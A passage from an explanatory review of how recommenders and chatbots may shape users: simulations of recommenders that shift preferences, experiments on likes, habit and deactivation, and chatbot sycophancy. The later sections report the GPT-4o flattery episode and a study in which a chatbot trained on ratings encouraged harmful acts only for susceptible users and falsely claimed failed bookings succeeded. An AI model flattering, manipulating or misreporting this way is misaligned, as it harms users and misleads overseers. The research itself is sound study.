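Kasirzadeh and Evans separate this behaviour from ordinary recommendation by comparing the real system with one trained the same way in an imaginary world where recommendations couldn't affect later preferences. If the two systems would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real system exploits what they call user tampering. Showing right-wing items to a left-wing user after learning her leanings seems to meet this definition, because the only benefit comes from changing her preferences.

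A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that repeated training still led to the polarising policy when an alternative was almost as good. However, the crude recommender also polarises partisans under the simulation's rule, because about three of its ten random choices would come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore shows that deliberate polarising added little reward, but not how well a recommender could do without polarising anyone.

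### Penalties for changing preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues showed the problem and also tried to train a recommender that avoids it. Each simulated user's taste is a point on a circle, and the user tends to choose items close to it. The users start near one another. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from those who move there. Users also shift their own tastes towards those the feed seems likely to satisfy, while trying not to lose enjoyment now. The team adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

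Ordinary engagement measures ignore such changes. A system could completely replace someone's tastes and still score well if she liked what she got afterwards. The team therefore judged each item a user chose in three ways: by her current preferences, by the preferences she started with, and by the preferences she would have developed if the feed had been random. The penalised recommender trained on the sum

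r(current) + ν₁ r(starting) + ν₂ r(random feed)

where r is how well the item suits those preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight. The results are average totals per simulated user:

| How well choices suited | Myopic | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
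| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender gained the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would earlier have considered slightly worse than nothing. The myopic recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift.

The penalty lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30 per cent, though Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe it as slight. The penalised recommender also got less engagement than the ordinary myopic one. In a second version, in which the recommenders trained on a learned imitation of the users, the penalty reduced engagement by about 14 per cent. Netflix tested its new ranker on about 10 per cent of its traffic for four weeks and reported a gain of 0.006 per cent on its main measure as a success. The measures aren't comparable, but a company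 that pursues gains of that size is unlikely to give up 14 per cent of engagement voluntarily.

A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so it would have to estimate them. The team recorded 10,000 sequences of ten choices by simulated users and trained a neural network on most of them to infer each user's changing preferences. The network could then forecast how a recommender would change users before its release. The team used the network as a safety check, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues used a similar model, trained to imitate people, to steer them. The forecasts ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the harmful long-horizon one. Judged by the users' starting preferences, its estimated score was 1.28, but its true score was −0.08.

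The penalty also requires a defensible estimate of how people would have changed anyway. A random feed influences people too, and in the simulation it moved them towards the other side of the circle. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the comparison should instead be a feed in order of posting, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and what to do if people would have become more polarised without the recommender. Comparing against people's starting preferences is simpler, but it penalises every change, including those that come from learning something. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar problem for systems that reward recommendations according to a fixed model of the user. If someone became interested in politics on her own, such a system would keep giving her the feed that suited her before.

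Designers can also try to train the system as though its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences, instead of penalising change. This removes the system's incentive to change users without giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues think this is often better, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. But the recommender could still change users by accident, as the myopic one did in the simulation.

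### How far ahead real systems look

The three simulations predate today's language-model recommenders. A sceptic could also object that real systems optimise only for the near future, and that the simulated users changed because the researchers had programmed them to.

Netflix's ranker learns from past viewing and doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations. Li and colleagues report that reinforcement learning brought further gains in preliminary tests, but they left it for future work because it was expensive to train. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that already ranks videos on YouTube's watch page as a reinforcement-learning system that estimates the long-term value of each possible ranking. However, its reward comes from what a user does within a session, which favours prolonging an evening's viewing more strongly than cultivating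 a taste that would increase viewing next month.

Companies also choose between versions of a recommender, and this choice can take into account effects over a longer period than the model itself considers. At YouTube, AI agents built on Google's Gemini language models now propose changes to the ranking model, including its reward formula. One agent tests ideas on recorded data. Another selects the most promising for trials on live users and compares them on business measures that take days or weeks to respond. Engineers then review the results. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run between one and ten. One new reward formula, which added a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with the site, raised YouTube's main overall measure by 0.05 per cent.

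This process resembles the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because versions that lead to better results later are more likely to survive. A version that did better by changing its users' tastes would count as an improvement like any other. Carroll, Chan and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that repeated retraining and tuning could push short-horizon systems towards long-term manipulation. With the invented numbers in the example of topics A and B, a member who made one choice a day would pass the break-even point after two weeks, so Netflix's four-week trial would have been long enough for such a change to improve a version's results.

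The resemblance is limited because YouTube's agents work under restrictions on some measures, and the company's possible reward signals include survey answers as well as viewing time. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report testing whether their gains came from changed tastes. Better matching of videos to existing tastes could explain all of the gains, so the results show that the necessary kind of selection exists but not that it has favoured changing what people want.

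The stronger objection is that all three simulations assume that recommendations change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also say they chose their set-up so that a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive. The simulations can show what a learning algorithm does if people change in a certain way, but not how much people change.

The incentive to change a user's interests depends heavily on how much the posts can change them. In the example, ten showings raised the user's interest in B from 40 to 90 per cent, which is probably far more than ten posts could do. If they raised it only to 65 per cent and still brought five clicks, it would take more than 30 rounds for changing her interests to bring more clicks than leaving them alone. At 60 per cent or less, it never would. It would also take longer if her new interest faded between visits, or if the unwanted posts made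 her close the app. Experiments with real feeds have measured some effects on users, but a small measured effect wouldn't rule out an incentive, since companies detect and keep very small gains.

### What a live platform would have to test

To settle the question, a platform would have to test whether a recommender finds users' tastes or changes them. It could randomly assign people to a recommender that maximises long-term engagement, one trained on the same data to maximise immediate engagement, or a chronological feed. After several months, it would offer everyone the same varied set of items and record what they chose and what they said they wanted. The comparison should include people who had stopped using the platform, because otherwise a change in who stayed could look like a change in taste.

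If the long-horizon group clicked more during the experiment but chose the same things as the others at the end, better matching would probably explain the extra clicks. If the groups chose differently and still did so weeks later, the recommender would have caused a preference shift, a lasting change in what people choose or say they want. The case that the recommender had an incentive to shift preferences would be stronger if additional groups with even longer planning horizons shifted further towards tastes that produce more engagement.

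The platform could also look for the pattern in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, in which the recommender shows items that get fewer clicks now but make other content more successful later. Such recommendations alone don't prove that the system is changing what users want, because it may also show unlikely items to learn what someone enjoys. Withholding them from a random group of users would help to tell these explanations apart. If the items only provided information, they should improve the system's predictions without changing what users choose from the common set.

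Outsiders can't run these experiments without a platform's cooperation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that Twitter withheld the trained weights of its models when it published parts of its code, and that companies have little reason to publish evidence that they manipulate users. X's update of 15 May 2026 added a working version of the process that selects and scores posts. That makes the ranking easier to study, but tracking how people's tastes change would require months of data on the same users.

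## What experiments show about social media feeds

In experiments on real users, researchers have mostly studied simpler questions than whether a recommender changes people's tastes over several months. They have tested whether likes affect how often people post, whether people use apps more than they would choose to, how people feel after leaving a platform, and whether people want the posts a feed selects for them. The results help show whether people use social media more than they enjoy or would choose on reflection, but not whether their tastes have changed.

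### Likes and the timing of posts

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, treated posting as equivalent to a rat pressing a lever, with likes in place of food. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used discussion forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

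Animals that can press a lever whenever they want press it faster when rewards come more often. One theory explains this as a balance between two costs. Acting quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing rewards, and waiting costs more when rewards are plentiful. Let τ be the gap between posts, C the person's sensitivity to effort, and R̄ the average rate of reward she has come to expect. A simplified version of the total cost is

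C/τ + R̄τ

which is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄). If R̄ quadruples, the best gap is half as long. The full model adjusts each person's gap after every post, using a prediction error that takes both costs into account.

For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, this model described the timing of posts better than one in which people post at their own steady rate regardless of likes. The gap between posts was about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent.

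These figures can't show that likes caused people to post sooner. Someone on holiday may post more often and also get more likes because her pictures are better. The team also estimated each user's reward rate with a model fitted to the same posting times, which builds in some agreement between the rates and the times. Another analysis without those estimates found that past likes helped predict when a user would next post, but it was also correlational.

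The team's experiment is better evidence of cause. In it, 176 people spent 25 minutes on an imitation social media site, where they could post memes as often as they wanted and receive likes that appeared to come from other participants. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce (p = 0.013). Likes can therefore speed up posting, although the effect was modest and the experiment covered only one short session.

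Likes affected some people less than others. One group of users had such low learning rates that likes barely affected when they posted. Instagram users with many followers seemed to value each additional like less, and participants in the experiment who reported more followers reacted less to the change in likes.

The results apply to people who post. People who only scroll receive no likes, so a model of posting can't explain how long they watch a feed.

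### Adolescents, likes and brain scans

*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* compares adolescents and adults using a similar model. The adolescents' Instagram records showed a higher learning rate, meaning recent likes had more influence on when they posted again. They posted every 2.2 days, compared with every 1.26 days for adults, but received about twice as many likes per post. The comparison is correlational, and young people may differ from adults in many other ways, including who follows them and what they post.

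In a separate experiment, participants scrolled through memes and posted their own for 14 minutes. A reduction in likes made adolescents feel worse than it made adults feel. The model of mood used there resembles the ordinary learning rule:

m ← m + η(δ − m)

where m is mood, δ is the prediction error and η sets how quickly mood changes. Getting fewer likes than expected makes δ negative and lowers mood. A person can therefore feel disappointed by a number of likes that would have pleased her a month earlier.

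A good fit between such models and behaviour doesn't show which brain processes produce the behaviour. According to the theory behind Lindström and colleagues' model, average dopamine levels track the average rate of reward. They cite a drug experiment in which raising dopamine made people respond faster, but they took no brain measurements of their own and acknowledge that their findings "cannot speak to the neurobiological basis" of reward learning on social media. The same equations could equally well describe a user who posts more after getting many likes because she has concluded that her friends enjoy her photographs.

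Lindström and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which likes and other social rewards activated much the same circuits as food or money. If an experimenter randomly varies how many likes people see in a scanner, the likes probably caused any clear difference in brain activity. But that activity doesn't necessarily make people return to the app at home.

Comparing teenagers who check social media often with those who rarely do provides weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned them to check more or less. A difference in their brains could have led to the checking or resulted from it, or loneliness could have contributed to both. Scanning the same teenagers over several years would help show which came first, but it wouldn't rule out a common cause. Researchers would have to get a random group to check less and then scan everyone again to find out whether checking changes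 the brain.

### Habit and self-control

People may use an app heavily because they enjoy it, so hours of use alone don't show a problem. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) looked for two other causes of heavy use. Habit formation, in economics, means that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. A self-control problem means using something more than one would have chosen in advance.

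Economists recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To detect habit formation, the economists offered a random group $2.50 for each hour of use they cut over three weeks. If people returned to their old level of use as soon as the payments stopped, there would be no sign of a habit.

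| Period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes less (39%) |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes less |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes less |

The reduction partly persisted, as habit formation predicts. "Habit" here has a broader meaning than the one psychologists test by making a reward less valuable. Participants might have used the apps less afterwards because notifications tempted them less, or because they had found something better to do in the evenings.

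The economists tested for self-control problems by randomly giving some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't immediately override a limit. Someone who always used her phone as much as she had planned would have little reason to set a limit. Yet 78 per cent of those with the tool set limits that constrained their use and kept using them until the last weeks of the study, without being paid to. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

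The estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use is larger than the effect measured in the experiment because it includes the effect of habit. Using less today reduces demand tomorrow, which reduces use again the day after. Allcott and colleagues modelled this process and calculated that removing self-control problems would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day. The experiment directly measured a fall of 22 minutes, and the rest depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. The economists also assumed that the limits had removed all self-control problems, which makes the estimate conservative in one respect.

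Participants seemed to understand their habits but not to act on that understanding. They accurately predicted that the bonus would have a lasting effect. People who knew that a bonus was coming could have made it easier to earn by cutting down beforehand, but they cut down only about 12 per cent as much as the model predicted for someone who fully accounted for the habit. The control group also repeatedly underestimated its future use, by about six minutes a day.

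Both the bonus and the limits reduced scores on a questionnaire about smartphone addiction. For example, people reported less mindless use and less lost sleep. The bonus also improved concentration, but it had no statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. This suggests people can dislike how much they use their phones even if that use doesn't make them generally unhappy.

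Participants were recruited through an advertisement for the study, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. The surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, so a tool hidden in a phone's settings would probably have less effect. The results don't isolate the effect of a feed's algorithm, because people might also struggle to stop messaging friends or reading websites.

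### What happens when people leave

Deactivation experiments test whether people feel better without a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which was run with researchers at Meta. It recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform, before the 2020 American election. A randomly chosen 27 per cent could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks, while the others could earn $25 by staying off for one week. Asking everyone to deactivate for at least a week reduced the risk that people would report feeling better simply because they knew they had been asked to leave.

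After six weeks, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Longer deactivation of Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes in the wider study. Psychological interventions improved emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations in a meta-analysis the researchers cite for comparison.

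People who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore mainly compared these platforms with other apps, and spending the time with friends might have had a different effect. The average may also hide differences between users. Deactivation appeared to help most among Facebook users over 35 and among women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram, but the team hadn't planned these comparisons in advance.

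Smaller studies have produced conflicting results. *Social media detox and youth mental health* describes a study of people aged 18 to 24 who were offered a one-week break after two weeks of normal use. According to Michigan Public (2025), 80 per cent accepted, and their use of five apps fell from about two hours to 30 minutes a day. Symptoms of depression fell by 24 per cent, anxiety by 16 per cent and insomnia by 14.5 per cent. HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* reports no change in loneliness and wide variation between participants.

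These improvements are much larger than those in the Meta experiment, but the study didn't randomly assign anyone to take a break. People who choose a break may expect it to help, and those who start it at a particularly bad time may improve anyway. The study also measured symptoms immediately after one week, so it can't show whether the benefits lasted.

Other experiments asked people to cut down but gave them less help. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes young adults who used social media for nearly three hours a day and were given a target of 30 minutes. Of the 346 people in the limit groups who provided later data, only 10 per cent met the target in even one week. In another study, of 229 people, the researchers raised the target to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half of the limit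 group never met it on any of the 21 days. Well-being didn't improve in either study. Since few people cut down enough, the results can't show what a larger reduction would have done.

Participants may have failed to comply because they had poor self-control, or because they had no strong wish to use social media less. The phone limits in *Digital Addiction* worked better, perhaps because people chose their own limits and the software enforced them.

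All these experiments also leave a person's friends on the platform. Felton (2026) argues that critics of social media are concerned about its mass adoption by teenagers, while a typical trial removes only one person. A girl who quits alone might miss her classmates' plans, but if the whole class quit at once, they might meet more often. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* summarises an argument that teenagers are caught in a "collective action trap", because each of them fears losing touch by quitting. A small effect when individuals quit doesn't rule out a larger effect when a whole group does, but it isn't evidence of one either.

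Most existing trials took place in the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a planned two-week experiment with more than 8,000 participants in 23 countries. The experiment should show whether the effects differ elsewhere.

### Engagement and stated preferences

Deactivating an account cuts off everything on a platform, from recommended posts to messages from family. A narrower test keeps people on the platform and compares different ways of choosing the posts they see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran such a test with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

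For each person, the team collected the first ten tweets chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed (the chronological feed). Participants saw the tweets shuffled together and rated what emotions the writer expressed, how each tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The effects below are in standard deviations, relative to the chronological feed.

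| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The algorithm selected angrier tweets than the chronological feed did, so the anger wasn't just a result of whom people followed. Participants still slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they were dissatisfied with its political tweets, which were also more hostile towards the other side. Whether such tweets have a lasting effect on readers' attitudes is a separate question.

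Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten or so tweets each person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based one. Part of that difference was inevitable, because the team used participants' ratings to select the tweets and then analysed reactions to those same tweets. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents, so following users' stated wishes could narrow the views they encounter.

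The team had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, while a platform has far more. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past some of them. The study also compared the feeds at one moment, so it couldn't detect changes in what people wanted.

### Other reasons for a gap between use and preference

Twitter found in internal experiments that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. If the ranking also shows them political tweets they say they don't want, their behaviour resembles the wanting without liking that Berridge found in rats. A headline or a notification could draw someone to a post she expects to dislike.

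However, the extra time may have come from other tweets, since participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection as a whole. Milli and colleagues didn't match each participant's ratings with that person's clicks, so their results can't show that participants spent longer on the tweets they had rejected.

Even a direct mismatch would have several possible explanations. Someone might enjoy celebrity gossip while reading it but regret the lost hour afterwards. She might read distressing news because she needs to know whether a war is getting closer to her family. Her survey answers could also describe the person she would like to be, or she might open the app from habit without much wanting to. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to measure effort, enjoyment in the moment and later approval for the same content.

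Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, measured wanting and liking. Participants repeatedly decided whether to perform an effortful task to earn time on TikTok. The team used a computational model of these choices to estimate how readily participants accepted such offers in general, separately from their sensitivity to the size of the reward or the amount of effort. This general readiness was the measure of wanting. To measure liking, the team asked participants how much they enjoyed the app.

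In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 worked to earn time on TikTok in one session and Netflix in another. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok. But people enjoyed TikTok less than Netflix and were no more willing to work for it, so the gap came from lower liking rather than the increased wanting that incentive-sensitisation theory predicts in addiction.

The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they didn't. Both groups worked for the ordinary app and for a version in black and white without sound. The people who felt addicted liked the ordinary app more than the others did, but there was no clear evidence that they wanted it more. They also showed no sign of responding less than the others when the app became worse.

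This is the most direct test of wanting without liking in a modern feed, and it counts against the simple claim that TikTok works like an addictive drug. The evidence is not decisive, though, because the data favoured equal wanting for TikTok and Netflix by only about three to one. Netflix also has its own recommender system, so both might produce strong wanting.

The result for the degraded app is also difficult to interpret. Removing the colour and sound lowered enjoyment by almost a full standard deviation, but the estimate of wanting barely changed across the whole sample. Taken literally, this means people were as willing to work for an app they liked much less, which could be a sign that wanting had separated from liking. The estimate might also be too insensitive to detect a change in wanting, or removing the colour and sound might have affected another part of the model.

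The task may also have missed the cue-triggered urges central to Berridge's theory. Participants considered a series of explicit offers, while a user at home may reach for her phone when it buzzes. Gunschera and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test reactions to cues.

### The dispute over addiction

People disagree about whether social media is addictive partly because they define addiction differently. *Digital Addiction* defines it as habit formation combined with self-control problems. A later policy brief by the same three economists, also titled *Digital addiction*, attributes about a third of social media use to addiction in this sense. Clinicians look for symptoms such as withdrawal, craving and continued use despite serious harm. Someone who scrolls for half an hour longer than she planned each night could fit the economists' definition without having a condition a doctor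 would diagnose.

Those who defend the term "social media addiction" point to similarities with recognised addictions. *Effect of attentional bias modification on social media addiction* cites research that found symptoms similar to those of gambling and substance abuse. According to Nautilus' *You may not need to slow your scroll*, the US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that excessive use could have neurological effects similar to those of substance abuse. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies with 35,520 participants, which estimated that 18.4 per cent of university students were addicted to social media.

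Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reached a much lower figure in a survey of 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that only 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, although about 18 per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5 per cent substantially agreed. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson says the true rate is probably lower still, because a professional would be unlikely to diagnose everyone in the at-risk group.

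The student meta-analysis and this survey don't necessarily contradict each other. Students are much younger than the people Anderson and Wood surveyed, and estimates can change considerably depending on the questionnaire and the cutoff score for addiction. Even a low rate can mean that many people are affected. Lindström and colleagues put Instagram's registered users at more than a billion, and 2 per cent of them would be over 20 million people.

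Questionnaires can also make the resemblance to drug addiction look stronger than it is. The widely used Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale covers features of substance addiction, including tolerance, withdrawal and relapse. Gunschera and colleagues found no relationship between scores on the scale and any of the study's three measures of addictive motivation. The scores can still predict poor mental health better than time spent online does. People may be reporting real distress or loss of control that has a different cause from drug addiction.

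The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the ICD-11, recognises gaming disorder. But *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents* notes that neither the ICD-11 nor the American manual, the DSM-5-TR, lists social media addiction as a separate disorder. Manuals can change as evidence accumulates, so the omission doesn't show that nobody has a serious problem with social media.

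Calling social media use an addiction may itself affect users. Nature Asia reports that Anderson and Wood found 4,383 American news articles with the phrase "social media addiction" over three years, and only 50 with "social media habit". In an experiment with 824 Instagram users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. These effects are a reason to be cautious about the word, but it could still be accurate.

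Anderson and Wood prefer to describe most excessive use as habit. But a low rate of addiction symptoms doesn't establish that the use is habitual, since people may use Instagram often because they value it. To test for habit, researchers would have to make Instagram less rewarding and check whether people kept opening it as before.

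## Approval, agreement and attachment in chatbots

A chatbot can supply approval itself. Likes on social media come from other people, so a platform can choose who sees a post but can't make anyone approve of it. A chatbot also answers every message within seconds, at any hour, and its answers can always be warm and admiring. If approval works as a reward, someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel and reads that she was right should come to expect that response and return with her next quarrel.

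Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Constant agreement or praise is predictable, unlike a slot machine's payouts, so users should quickly form a strong expectation of it and quickly lose that expectation if it stops. Praise from a chatbot that praises everything also carries little information, but this makes it less appealing only if the user notices.

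### How user ratings favour agreement

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it writes answers to prompts, and training makes answers that score highly on several reward signals more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the company sets the weight of each.

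A change in those weights can reverse which answer wins. Suppose the score is

R = (1 − w)q + wu

where q is the quality of an answer, u is how well users rate it, and w is the weight on user ratings. In this invented example, a candid answer has a q of 0.8 and a u of 0.5, while a flattering one has a q of 0.6 and a u of 0.8.

| Weight on user ratings | Score of candid answer | Score of flattering answer |
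|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Once w passes 0.4, training favours the flattering answer, even though nobody at the company asked for flattery.

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

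The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much, because the company didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without them.

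OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other measures. A model trained to earn those ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Trials of new feeds have the same weakness when they measure success by the behaviour the feed was trained to produce.

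In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help if people come to regret having been flattered, but it would help less if they keep enjoying it.

### Different answers for susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user ratings could produce a chatbot that behaves badly only with the people who reward it for doing so. Such a chatbot would probably be harder to notice than one that flatters everyone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers.

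In each round of training, the team collected conversations, picked out those with especially good or bad ratings, and adjusted the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The next round used new conversations with the adjusted model.

In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users gave high ratings for encouragement, the chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds. In a later version, only some users were susceptible. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist, while the other users were described as more independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

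Training can teach a chatbot to treat users differently because this gets the most approval. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve of encouragement and 980 approve of sound advice. Encouraging everyone gets 20 good ratings and giving everyone sound advice gets 980, but giving each group the response it approves of gets all 1,000. Targeting adds only 20 good ratings over giving everyone sound advice, yet training still found it. The result also held when the team's descriptions distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

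The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety data made little difference to the therapist's behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but it caused a subtler problem in another setting, where a chatbot's attempts to book tickets failed without the user seeing the error. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish the therapist trained with 2 per cent susceptible users from the original model.

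These results show what the training method can do when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real people would reward them. A simulated user with a written character description may also be easier to classify than a real person who types two lines about a bad day. Williams and colleagues found that training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about chatbots that cultivate a user's dependence over months.

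The GPT-4o update came less than six months later. It suggests that ratings from real users can push a deployed chatbot towards agreement, but OpenAI didn't report that the model had singled out susceptible people. A chatbot needs information about users to single them out, and memory of earlier conversations could provide it. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. An outside team could test for targeting by asking a chatbot the same question from many accounts with different histories and comparing the answers.

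### What agreement does to a user's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophantic answers are before testing their effects on people. Across 11 widely used models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models affirmed the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Because the forum had blamed every writer, an inaccurate model with no tendency to flatter would also have affirmed some of them.

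Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved. Participants who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of those who received sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who didn't.

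In another experiment, telling participants that an answer came from an AI system didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgement, although they rated identical text more highly when they believed a person had written it. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. They evidently took its agreement as information about the conflict, which may partly explain why they found it rewarding.

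Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison sets agreement against disapproval with no neutral answer between them, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people feel worse about their behaviour. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic version hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that agreement alone could have a smaller effect than Cheng and colleagues' figures show.

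Liking and wanting both rose in these experiments. People rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13 per cent more willing to return for similar questions. The evidence for the "dependence" claimed in the paper's title is thin, because the experiments measured people's intention to return after only one conversation and didn't track whether they came back.

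### Liking and wanting over several weeks

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Ordinary models tend to agree with users, so the team made the neutral chatbot by using a second model to remove validating language from the first model's answers.

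People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also felt better after each conversation, but this benefit stayed flat or declined slightly. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, this gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

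The smaller gap appeared early and then persisted, and positive feelings after the conversations statistically accounted for about a third of it. People who enjoyed the chatbot more were also more inclined to use it. These findings count against reading the results as the start of a split, in which the desire to use the chatbot grows as the enjoyment fades. The study had little chance of detecting compulsive use in any case, because the team paid participants to hold a fixed number of conversations.

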